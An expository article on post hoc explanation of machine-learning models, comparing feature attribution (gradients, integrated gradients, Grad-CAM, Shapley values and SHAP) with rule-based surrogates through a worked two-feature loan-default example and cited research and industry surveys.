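# Feature attribution and rule-based approximation: what they explain about a model and what they leave unresolved

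## What it means to explain a model after it has been trained

Feature attribution and rule-based approximation are two families of methods for explaining the outputs of machine-learning models. Feature attribution scores each input for its part in an output. Rule-based approximation replaces the model, or one of its decisions, with if-then rules that a person can read. Engineers apply both to trained models, usually because the model is too large to read and someone, such as a loan officer, bank supervisor, doctor or rejected applicant, wants reasons for its output.

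### Why some models cannot be read

These methods treat a trained model as a function that takes a list of features (input variables such as income, a pixel or a word) and returns an output, such as the probability that a borrower will default. Training adjusts the function's internal numbers, its parameters, until the outputs fit a set of past cases.

Some models are simple enough for people to inspect directly. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, give decision trees, rule lists and scoring systems as examples. Such models are called interpretable, and they need no separate explanation because, as Lundberg and Lee (2017) put it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

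In British finance, the most common type of model in 2024 was the boosted ensemble of trees, which made up 32% of the AI uses that firms reported for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). The training algorithm builds small decision trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and the model's output is the sum of all the trees. Anyone can read a single tree, but an ensemble may hold several hundred, and income may appear in most of them, with a different threshold each time and under different conditions on the other features. The effect of income therefore can't be read from any one part of the model, because it depends on the sum of the trees and changes with the applicant's other features.

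Neural networks present a similar difficulty. Each unit in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple curved or kinked function to that sum, and passes the result to the next layer. Beyond the first layer, a weight no longer corresponds to any one feature. Networks are also very large. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for financial regulators, contrasts the 175 billion parameters of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 with an estimate that people can take in about seven rules or nodes.

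An engineer who has the model's file can print all its parameters, so secrecy is not the main obstacle to explaining it. Secrecy does become an obstacle when a bank buys the model from a vendor. In the Bank of England's survey, 46% of firms using or planning to use AI said they only partly understood the technologies they had, largely because other companies had built them.

A post hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run after training. It can be local, covering one output, or global, covering the model's behaviour over all its inputs. Other terms are less settled. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for why a model gave an output and "interpretability" for how its inner workings led to that output, but they note that the US standards agency NIST uses the two words the other way round.

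### One declined loan, explained in two ways

The methods are easiest to compare on a model whose workings are known in full. Suppose a bank estimates the risk of default from two features. Let *a* be 1 if the applicant has missed a payment and 0 otherwise, and let *b* be 1 if the applicant has high debt and 0 otherwise. The model is

f = 0.1 + 0.2a + 0.1b + 0.4ab

and the bank declines any loan with a risk of 0.5 or more. There are only four kinds of applicant.

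| Applicant | a | b | Default risk | Decision | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | approve | 40% |
| Missed payment only | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | approve | 10% |
| High debt only | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | approve | 10% |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | decline | 40% |

The last term of the formula is an interaction, which means that the combined effect of two features differs from the sum of their separate effects. A missed payment alone raises the risk by 0.2, and high debt alone raises it by 0.1. Together they raise it by 0.7, which is 0.4 more than the sum.

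Now take an applicant with both problems, whom the bank declines. An attribution is a list of numbers, one per feature, that scores each feature's part in the output. It needs a baseline, a reference input for comparison, and the natural one here is the applicant with neither problem. The risk is 0.8 for the first and 0.1 for the second, so there is a difference of 0.7 to account for. One possible attribution is

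missed payment: +0.4, high debt: +0.3

Each feature gets its separate effect plus half of the 0.4 that the two produce jointly. Halving is a convention, because an analyst could instead give the whole joint effect to the missed payment and get 0.6 and 0.1, which also add up to 0.7.

A rule for the same decision looks quite different:

IF missed payment AND high debt THEN decline

The rule holds for every applicant who meets its condition, and it shows that the refusal depended on both problems. It contains no amounts, so it doesn't show that the estimated risk was 0.8 or that a missed payment alone counts for more than high debt alone. The attribution gives the amounts but can mislead. A reader might subtract the 0.3 for high debt from 0.8, get 0.5, and conclude that the applicant would still be declined after paying off the debt. The model's output in that case is 0.3, and the bank would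 approve the loan.

Rules can also stand in for the whole model as a surrogate, which is a simpler model fitted to the original model's outputs. Suppose the surrogate is the single rule "decline if there is a missed payment, otherwise approve". It gives the same decision as the model for everyone except the 10% of applicants with a missed payment and low debt. Fidelity is how often a surrogate's outputs match the model's on a stated set of inputs, so this rule has a fidelity of 90%. If the four kinds of applicant were equally common, its fidelity would be 75%. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) defines accuracy as agreement with the true outcomes and fidelity as agreement with the network, so a surrogate that copies a bad model exactly, errors included, has perfect fidelity.

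Yet the single rule leaves out debt, which determines the decision for every applicant who has missed a payment. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the model's output depends on, and this rule does not. Its fidelity is still 90% because missed payments and high debt usually occur together in this population, so one can serve as a sign of the other. Such correlations are common in real data, so high fidelity is weak evidence of faithfulness.

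Authors do not always separate the two terms. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) call an explanation "locally faithful" when it matches the model's behaviour near the case being explained, which is closer to fidelity as defined here. They grant that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model, so they settle for this local match. They warn that features that matter near one case may not matter overall, and vice versa.

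### Five questions for someone defending a model

A request to explain a model can mean several things. Someone who has to defend a model may face at least these five questions.

1. Why this output? The declined applicant wants to know what counted against them. Attributions and single-decision rules both address this directly. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues repeat an example from insurance, in which a customer learns that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%.

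2. What change would alter it? In the loan example, removing either problem is enough, since the risk falls to 0.3 without the debt and to 0.2 without the missed payment. Only the debt is something the applicant can still do anything about. An explanation that names the smallest change needed for a different outcome is a counterfactual explanation. As the calculation with 0.3 and 0.5 showed, an attribution does not reliably supply one.

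3. Does the model use something it should not? This might be a protected characteristic, a stand-in for one, or an accident of the data. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was heavily correlated with the diagnosis. A model trained on such data can score well in testing and be useless in a clinic. They argue that the fault would be very hard to find from the predictions and raw data, and much easier to find if the ID number turned up in a list of influential features.

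4. Will it hold under new conditions? Only a fifth of the applicants in the loan example have exactly one of the two problems, so a bank would have comparatively few cases from which to learn how they behave. If a recession pushed many reliable payers into high debt, the model's output of 0.2 for that group would suddenly matter a great deal. An explanation can show that the model gives 0.2. Whether 0.2 is still the right figure depends on the world, and the bank needs new data to find out.

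5. Can an outsider check the answer? With the formula in hand, anyone can verify every number above. A customer who receives only "missed payment +0.4, high debt +0.3" cannot, and would have no way to tell those figures from 0.6 and 0.1. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list the lack of any accepted measure of an explanation's correctness among the limitations of current techniques. Bought-in models make checking harder still.

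Different people ask these questions. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues associate local explanations mainly with individual customers and global ones with developers, validators and regulators. Some of the questions also carry legal duties, which differ between jurisdictions. Vidal and Ferry caution that explanations can be misleading or unstable and that people can manipulate them, which applies to all five questions.

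### From rule extraction to LIME and SHAP

Rule-based explanation is the older of the two families. Expert systems of the 1970s, such as the medical program MYCIN, could list the rules behind a conclusion because they consisted of rules that people had written by hand. A neural network contains no such list, so researchers began trying to extract rules from trained networks. El Mekkaoui and colleagues, who reviewed 89 papers on the subject, date the first method to 1988. Many more followed in the 1990s, and a major machine-learning conference held a workshop on rule extraction in 1996. Interest then declined, possibly along with interest in neural networks, but has revived in recent years.

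The early researchers took two main approaches. Some opened the network, derived rules for each unit inside it and combined them. Others treated the network as a black box and derived rules from its inputs and outputs alone; *X-TREPAN* (2015) gives the algorithm TREPAN as an example. The black-box approach needs no knowledge of what is inside, so it can work on almost any kind of model. The term "fidelity" also dates from this period. According to El Mekkaoui and colleagues, a 1995 classification of rule-extraction methods already graded rules separately on fidelity and accuracy, and on how easily people could understand them.

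Attribution became popular later, through two methods. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, fits a small linear model to the original model's outputs for inputs near one case and uses the coefficients as scores. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, divides an output among the features using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. Lundberg and Lee also showed that six existing methods, including LIME, all explain an output as a constant plus one number per feature, which add up to approximately that output.

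They argued that any explanation of a model's prediction is itself a simpler model. On this view, the two families are closely related. LIME builds a surrogate for the model in a small region around one case, and its output is an attribution. Ribeiro and colleagues' general definition of LIME also allowed a decision tree or a list of rules in place of the linear model.

### How widely people use them

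Attribution is now much more common than rule-based approximation, at least where usage has been surveyed. The Bank of England surveyed 118 British financial firms and found that 81% of those using AI in 2024 used some explanation method. The most popular methods were feature importance, a general ranking of a model's features, at 72%, and SHAP, at 64%. Over half of the firms used three or more methods.

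SHAP also ranks first in smaller counts from other fields. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) classed 51 uses of explanation methods as post hoc. SHAP was the most common method, with 17 uses, followed by Grad-CAM, which highlights regions of an image, with seven. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 experts who build language software. Eight had used SHAP-based methods, seven LIME, and six gradient-based methods, usually alongside SHAP or LIME.

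Scientists also use these tools to look for patterns in nature, treating the model as a summary of the data. A literature search in *Rule of Thumb* (2026) found 56 papers that used explanation methods to form new scientific hypotheses, and 39 of them relied on SHAP. That proportion is probably higher than in science generally, because "SHAP" was one of the search terms.

All of these figures measure popularity, and a method can be popular because its software is free and runs on any model. The models in use are also changing. Foundation models, which include large language models, accounted for 17% of AI uses in the Bank of England's 2024 survey. In the 2026 edition, generative AI made up 56% of the systems that firms reported, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The two categories do not match exactly, and the regulators cautioned against comparing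 the surveys directly because the respondents and scope had changed. Still, generated text is a growing part of what firms must explain, and Singapore's financial regulator observed in 2024 that established methods for explaining it are generally lacking.

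## Attribution from gradients: saliency maps and integrated gradients

The simplest way to attribute a neural network's output to its input features is to use the gradient, which engineers already compute during training. The gradient of an output is a list of numbers, one per feature, each of which is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. The backpropagation algorithm computes all these rates in a single pass, working backwards from the output layer by layer.

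In the loan example, *a* and *b* are either 0 or 1, but the formula accepts any value in between, so we can treat them as continuous. The rate of change is then 0.2 + 0.4b for a missed payment and 0.1 + 0.4a for high debt. The gradient is (0.6, 0.5) for the declined applicant, who has both problems, and (0.2, 0.1) for an applicant with neither. The rates differ between the applicants because the two problems interact.

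Gradient methods suit neural networks much better than the boosted trees common in British finance. A tree's output jumps at its thresholds and is flat between them, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map displays the gradient as a picture. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight, so the size of the weight is a natural measure of the pixel's importance. A deep network is not linear, but near any one image it is approximately linear, with the gradient as its weights. They took the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel, kept the largest value across the colour channels, and plotted the result. The bright pixels are those where a small change would most affect the score for the chosen class, such as "dog".

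Simonyan and colleagues expected these pixels to lie on the object itself. They used the maps to locate objects in a 2013 image-recognition competition and had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. Their network had learned only from image labels, not object locations, yet the maps contained some information about where objects were. But because the maps use absolute values, they don't show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score.

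### When an important feature has a gradient of zero

Suppose a model's output depends only on *x*, the number of missed payments. The output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero because a slight change in *x* has no effect, even though the missed payments are the only reason the output is 1 and not 0. This problem is called saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the same function to show that a gradient can give no credit to a feature that accounts for the whole output.

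Saturation also occurs in real networks. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) describes an experiment that gradually brightened photographs from black to full intensity and recorded the output of the image classifier Inception V4. The score for the correct class rose early and then flattened. At full intensity the score was barely changing, so the gradient there revealed little about how the score had risen.

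One common variant, gradient times input, multiplies each gradient by the value of its feature. According to *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), this product estimates how much the output would change if the input were set to zero. It still fails under saturation, where the gradient is zero and so the score is too. It also handles interactions badly. For the declined applicant both features equal 1, so the scores are again 0.6 and 0.5. They sum to 1.1, although removing both problems lowers the risk by only 0.7. Each score includes the full joint effect of 0.4, so the sum counts it twice.

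### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) computes gradients with respect to a late layer of an image network instead of the pixels. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of small grids, called feature maps, each of which records where some pattern appears in the image. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of every map, then averages the gradients within each map to get that map's weight. It adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero. The result is a coarse heat map, 14 by 14 cells in the paper's networks, which is enlarged to cover the image. Unlike the gradient maps in the paper's comparison, the heat map changed clearly with the class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the "cat" map covered only the cat.

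Grad-CAM's use of a single weight per feature map is a weakness, because later layers may use one part of a map and ignore another. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a network with some connections fixed at zero, so that the bottom 24% of the image could not affect its output. The network still reached 87% accuracy when allowed five guesses per image, but Grad-CAM highlighted areas in the disconnected part. Grad-CAM had earlier passed tests that check whether a saliency map changes when the network's parameters are randomised, so passing them does not rule out this kind of error.

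### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' answer to saturation was to collect gradients all the way from a baseline to the input. Their method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline *x′* to the input *x*, changing all the features in proportion. A number α records progress, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The attribution of feature *i* is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

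The integral is the feature's average gradient along the line, and the method multiplies it by the difference between the feature's input and baseline values. In the missed-payments example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average is 0.5, so the attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is the whole change in the output.

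For the declined applicant, take the applicant with neither problem as the baseline. Every point on the line has a = b = α. The two gradients there are 0.2 + 0.4α and 0.1 + 0.4α, and α averages 0.5, so

missed payment: 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.40

high debt: 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.30

These are the same scores as in the attribution given earlier for this applicant, and they sum to 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

The gradient (0.6, 0.5) gives the effect of changing one feature from its current value, while the integrated gradients (0.40, 0.30) split the 0.7 difference in risk between this applicant and the baseline into a share for each feature. In this model, the risk is linear in each feature when the other is fixed, so the gradient is also right for a large change. For example, paying off the debt lowers the risk by 0.5, to 0.3. In most networks, the gradient would be accurate only for small changes.

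The integral can't be solved by hand for a real network, so software averages the gradients at *m* evenly spaced points on the line. In Sundararajan and colleagues' version, the last point is the input itself. With *m* = 1, the method therefore reduces to the gradient at the input multiplied by the distance from the baseline, and the loan scores are 0.6 and 0.5. With 20 points they are 0.41 and 0.31, and with 100 they are 0.402 and 0.302. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum of the scores within 5% of the difference in output between the input and the baseline, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to compare the sum with that difference and add points if the two disagree.

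This check tests only the accuracy of the numerical integration. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) includes a proof that any shortfall in the sum equals the integration error, so a perfect total is not evidence that the baseline was sensible.

Integrated gradients has exposed faults in networks. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, and found that the name "charles" pushed the network towards "yes or no". In a chemistry network, atoms with different neighbours received identical scores because the network's design did not fully combine the information about atoms and their bonds.

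### Three axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues could not find an experiment to distinguish a bad explanation from a bad model, so they argued from axioms, which are properties any attribution method should have.

- Completeness: the attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Integrated gradients satisfy this because adding up a function's rate of change along a path gives its total change.
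- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in just one feature and their outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. The plain gradient fails this in the missed-payments example. A companion axiom, often called dummy, gives zero to any feature that the function does not depend on.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every possible input get the same attributions, however their insides differ.

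DeepLIFT, another remedy for saturation, violates the third axiom. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) describes how DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity with its activity on a reference input and passes the differences back to the features, which works even where the gradient is zero. But Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that compute the same function and receive different DeepLIFT scores. The scores can differ because the chain rule, which makes gradients independent of a network's internal layout, does not hold for differences between two separate points.

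### Choosing the baseline

For images, the usual baseline is a black picture, which Sundararajan and colleagues recommended because it contains no objects. The formula multiplies each average gradient by x_i − x′_i, which is zero for a black pixel. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, give the example of a blackbird. A network may well recognise the bird by its black feathers, but integrated gradients with a black baseline give those pixels no credit. A white baseline would cause the same problem for a swan's white feathers.

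Zero can also be a bad baseline for tabular data. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a medical model with blood sugar as a feature. With an all-zero baseline, a patient with a blood sugar of zero would get an attribution of zero for that feature, even though such a level would be fatal.

The loan example shows how much the baseline matters. The applicant and the model are the same in every row below.

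| Baseline | Missed payment | High debt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant with neither problem | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Applicant with a missed payment only | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average applicant (a = b = 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| All four kinds, weighted by their shares | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.39 |

All four rows satisfy completeness, but their totals differ because the baselines have different risks. When the baseline is someone who has also missed a payment, the declined applicant's missed payment gets a score of zero because the two have it in common. That score is a correct answer to "why was I declined when that person was approved?", but it would be wrong to conclude from it that missed payments don't matter.

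A baseline set to the average applicant has half a missed payment, which no real applicant can have. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns of the same problem in models of physical systems, where the mean state may never occur. It also treats an explicit baseline as a possible advantage, because the baseline makes clear what question the attribution answers.

Researchers have proposed many other baselines. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares several for images:

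- The valid image farthest from the original gives every pixel some distance to move, but it contains a lot of information about the original, so it is a poor stand-in for missing information.
- A blurred copy looks more like missing information. It gives less credit to pixels that resemble their neighbours, so it favours edges and fine texture.
- Random noise avoids favouring one colour. Any single draw may still match some pixels by chance, so the user has to average over many draws.
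- Expected gradients average over baselines drawn from the training data, as in the last row of the loan table. They need more samples to converge, and the user now has to defend a choice of population.

The article reaches no conclusion about which baseline is best. A user can also choose the baseline to fit a particular question. For tumour detection in tissue slides, *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) takes baselines from tumour-free slides. The maps then concern what distinguishes a tumour slide from a healthy one, which is probably what a pathologist wants to know. Someone must first decide which contrast is relevant.

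### Changing the path

Other remedies change the path between baseline and input. A straight path introduces fine texture at the same rate as everything else in an image. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that this texture causes erratic gradients early on the path, which leave speckles in the final map. Their method breaks the difference between the baseline and the image into components and adds the largest first, so that broad shapes generally appear before detail. It produces cleaner maps with little extra computation. An earlier method, *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), uses the gradients at each step to choose which features to change next, starting with the least important.

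*Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020) uses a path of progressively less blurred copies of the input, which removes the need to pick a baseline for images and sounds. Blurring has no obvious equivalent for tabular data such as loan applications.

A cleaner map isn't necessarily more faithful to the model. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a network that recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by relying heavily on a patch added to the corner of each image. An edge detector, which ignores the network, produced a more convincing picture than the correct attribution did. Kim and colleagues state that neither their way of choosing a path nor the straight line guarantees faithfulness.

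### What the axioms guarantee

In the loan example, the axioms determine the attributions once the baseline is fixed, provided we add two more from the 2017 paper. Linearity means that the attributions for a sum of functions are the sums of their separate attributions, so we can take the formula term by term. The term 0.2a depends only on the missed payment, which gets 0.2, and debt gets 0.1 from its own term in the same way. Symmetry requires equal scores for features that play identical roles and have equal values, so each gets half of the 0.4 in the joint term. The totals are 0.4 for the missed payment and 0.3 for debt.

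For other functions, the same axioms allow more than one attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model whose output is the smaller of two features, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first feature because it is the smaller one along the whole line. The Shapley value, a feature's average contribution over all orders in which features can be added, gives each feature half the credit. It also satisfies all these axioms, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two results "somewhat subjective".

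They nevertheless claimed that only path methods, meaning integrated gradients and its relatives with other paths, satisfy dummy, linearity, completeness and implementation invariance. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that this claim is false as the 2017 paper intended it. The original theorem came from economics, where it was about sharing the cost of a project. It assumed that more demand never lowers the cost, but a network's output can fall as a feature rises. Without that assumption, methods whose paths double back also satisfy the axioms. Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the result by adding an axiom that no feature may get a negative score if no feature lowers the output anywhere between the baseline and the input. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives several sets of axioms, each of which singles out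 integrated gradients within a stated class of methods.

These are sound theorems, but they concern how to divide a total. They don't make the scores sufficient for predicting a decision. Consider a second bank with the model

g = 0.1 + 0.4a + 0.3b

For an applicant with both problems, g also gives 0.8, and its integrated gradients from the same baseline are also 0.40 and 0.30. But if the applicant pays off the debt, g gives 0.5 and the bank still declines the loan, while the original model gives 0.3 and the bank approves it. The attributions don't show this difference because integrated gradients divides the interaction's effect between the two scores. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that they had not addressed interactions, and Bilodeau and colleagues have since proved a much more general limit.

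The axioms also do not guarantee stability. Lundstrom and colleagues proved that in networks with kinked functions, which are very common, there may be no fixed limit on how fast the attributions change as the input changes.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, object to the axioms themselves. They prove that for a smooth model, any method satisfying completeness, dummy and linearity gives the gradient at some chosen point, times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. The remainder is small if the model is nearly linear and the method is stable. They conclude that the axioms push all such methods towards gradient times input and may give them the same faults. In the loan example, gradient times input gives (0.6, 0.5) and the remainder is −0.2 for each feature, which is not negligible. Their bound on the remainder also grows with the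 number of features and the curvature of the model, so it may be too loose to be of much use for a large, strongly curved network.

Their alternative keeps only linearity. It starts with simple models that output 1 inside a box of input values and 0 outside it. The user decides what the attributions for such a box should be, and the method builds up the attributions for any other model by adding boxes together. One choice scores each feature by the model's average output when that feature keeps its value and the others vary evenly over their range. The declined applicant then gets 0.55 for the missed payment and 0.50 for high debt. These are average risks, so they need not sum to 0.7. But a feature that the model ignores, such as the applicant's shoe size, would get 0.35, the average risk over all values of *a* and *b*, and the dummy axiom is meant to prevent such scores.

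Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. They recommend that anyone who publishes attributions also report the assumptions behind them. For the loan, that would mean reporting the scores of 0.40 and 0.30 along with the baseline (an applicant with neither problem), the straight path, and the number of points used to approximate the integral.

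## Attribution by removing features: Shapley values and SHAP

Another way to measure how much a feature contributes to an output is to remove the feature and see how much the output changes. This needs no gradient, so it works on boosted trees as well as neural networks. But when features interact, the change depends on which other features have already been removed. If the declined applicant pays off the debt, the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.3. For someone with no missed payment, paying off the debt lowers the risk only from 0.2 to 0.1. High debt therefore accounts for 0.5 of the risk if it is removed first, but only 0.1 if it is removed after the missed payment.

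The Shapley value deals with this by averaging over all the orders. Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician and economist, published it in 1953 as a way to divide the joint earnings of players in a cooperative game. To explain a model, the method treats the features as the players and the output as their earnings.

### The formula

The arithmetic is easier to follow if we add features instead of removing them. We start from the applicant with neither problem, whose risk is 0.1, and introduce the declined applicant's two values one at a time.

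| Order | Missed payment adds | High debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment first | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 |
| High debt first | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 |

For the general case, let the value function v(S) be the output we assign to the model when only the features in the set S are known. A feature *i* added to S contributes v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

With *d* features there are d! possible orders. The features in S can come before *i* in |S|! arrangements, and the remaining features can follow it in (d − |S| − 1)! arrangements, so *i* arrives directly after S in |S|!(d − |S| − 1)! of the orders. Averaging over all of them gives

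φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|!(d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain *i*. With three features, for example, a feature's contribution when it comes first has weight 1/3, its contribution when it comes last also has weight 1/3, and its contributions after each of the other two features alone have weight 1/6 each.

### What the axioms fix, and what they leave open

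Shapley proved that this is the only way of sharing that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores sum to v with all features known minus v with none known. This is the completeness axiom of integrated gradients.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set get equal scores.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- Linearity: the scores for a sum of two value functions are the sums of the separate scores.

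The proof goes term by term, as with the loan formula. Any value function is a sum of terms, each equal to a fixed amount when every feature in some group is present and zero otherwise. For each term, dummy requires that features outside the group get zero, and symmetry and efficiency require that features inside it split the amount equally. By linearity, each feature's total attribution is the sum of its shares, so these four conditions determine it uniquely.

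Symmetry can't be dropped, because a method that always introduces high debt first satisfies the other three axioms but gives 0.6 to the missed payment and 0.1 to the debt. Lundberg and Lee, who built SHAP on the Shapley value, claimed that symmetry was redundant. Their uniqueness theorem lists three other properties: the scores add up to the output, absent features get zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much to every set. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, refuted the claim by applying a fixed-order method to the product of three features. The method has all three properties but gives all the credit to the last feature. The theorem holds once symmetry is added as a requirement.

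The more serious gap is that a model doesn't fully determine v. In a game, every group of players has a payoff, but a model has no output for an applicant whose debt is unknown. Someone has to define that output, and each definition creates a different game with its own unique Shapley value. According to Sundararajan and Najmi, so many definitions are in use that the uniqueness result is "meaningless" as an argument for any particular set of scores.

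### Three value functions for the same applicant

One early approach was to retrain the model without the missing features. This is expensive, and it explains a whole family of models when the bank has used only one of them. The usual definitions keep the model and fill in the unknown features:

- A fixed-baseline value function takes their values from one reference input.
- A marginal value function draws them from the whole population, whatever the known features are, and averages the outputs.
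- A conditional value function draws them only from people who share the known values, and averages the outputs.

For the declined applicant, with the shares of applicants given earlier, the results are as follows.

| Value function | v, nothing known | v, missed payment known | v, high debt known | v, both known | Score, missed payment | Score, high debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline (0, 0) | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
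| Marginal | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Conditional | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.205 | 0.185 |

The last two rows differ because the two problems usually occur together. When only the missed payment is known, the marginal function weights 0.8 and 0.3 equally, because half of all applicants have high debt, and gives 0.55. But 80% of people with a missed payment have high debt, so the conditional function gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70. If the features were independent, the two functions would give the same values.

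The first two pairs of scores match those from integrated gradients with the same baselines, because the loan formula contains nothing more complicated than a product of two features. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example where the two methods differ. For the function (x₁ + x₂)³, with an input of (5, 1) and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give scores of 180 and 36, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46.

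*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested eight variants with people who review cases for fraud. One variant draws each unknown feature separately, which breaks even the links among the unknown features. For the declined applicant, it gives 0.25 and 0.20.

The user must also decide which output to explain. If the output is the decision, 1 for decline and 0 for approve, the fixed baseline gives each problem a score of 0.5, because the bank declines only when both are present. The scores no longer reflect the missed payment's larger effect on the risk. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) shows that a feature's score can change sign depending on whether the output is the model's probability, its decision or its log-odds, which are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that an event happens to the probability that it doesn't.

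### Computing the scores

The exact formula needs v for every subset of the features, and *d* features have 2^d subsets. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, and thirty have more than a billion. For models in general the problem is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting problems for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. Software therefore approximates the scores or uses the structure of a particular kind of model.

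The simplest approximation averages a feature's contributions over a random sample of orders. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, needs fewer runs of the model for similar accuracy. It treats the scores as the coefficients of a linear regression and chooses them to minimise

Σ_S π(S) × [ v(S) − φ₀ − Σ_{i in S} φ_i ]², with π(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ]

Here φ₀ is the value of v when no features are known, and C(d, |S|) is the number of subsets of the same size as S. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty set and the full set, which forces the fit to be exact for those two sets. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights the regression returns the Shapley values.

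With two features, the result is easy to check. Relative to the fixed baseline, the missed payment alone adds 0.2, high debt alone adds 0.1, and together they add 0.7. The two scores must sum to 0.7 while staying as close as possible to 0.2 and 0.1. The two single-feature sets have equal weight, so the regression splits the remaining 0.4 equally, giving scores of 0.4 for the missed payment and 0.3 for high debt.

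When there are many features, KernelSHAP fits the regression to a sample of subsets. The weights favour very small and very large subsets. With ten features, a subset of one gets 70 times the weight of a subset of five. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, explain that most subsets therefore matter very little, and that it is efficient to sample them in proportion to their weights.

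### The shortcut for trees

TreeSHAP makes exact computation practical for the boosted trees that banks often use. Linearity lets it treat each tree separately and add the results. Within a tree, the path to each leaf tests only a few features, so the others can't affect that leaf's contribution to the scores. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) describes how the algorithm moves down the tree and tracks what proportion of all feature subsets would reach each leaf, without listing the subsets one by one.

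For T trees with at most L leaves each and a maximum depth of D, the running time grows in proportion to T × L × D² and does not depend on the total number of features. With 500 trees, 64 leaves per tree and a depth of 6, the product is about 1.2 million.

TreeSHAP still needs a value function, and its software offers two. The "background" version is marginal and averages over a reference dataset. The "path-dependent" version uses only counts stored in the tree during training. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) describes how this second version handles each split. If the split tests a known feature, the method follows the applicant's branch. If it tests an unknown feature, the method averages the branches, weighted by how many training cases went down each.

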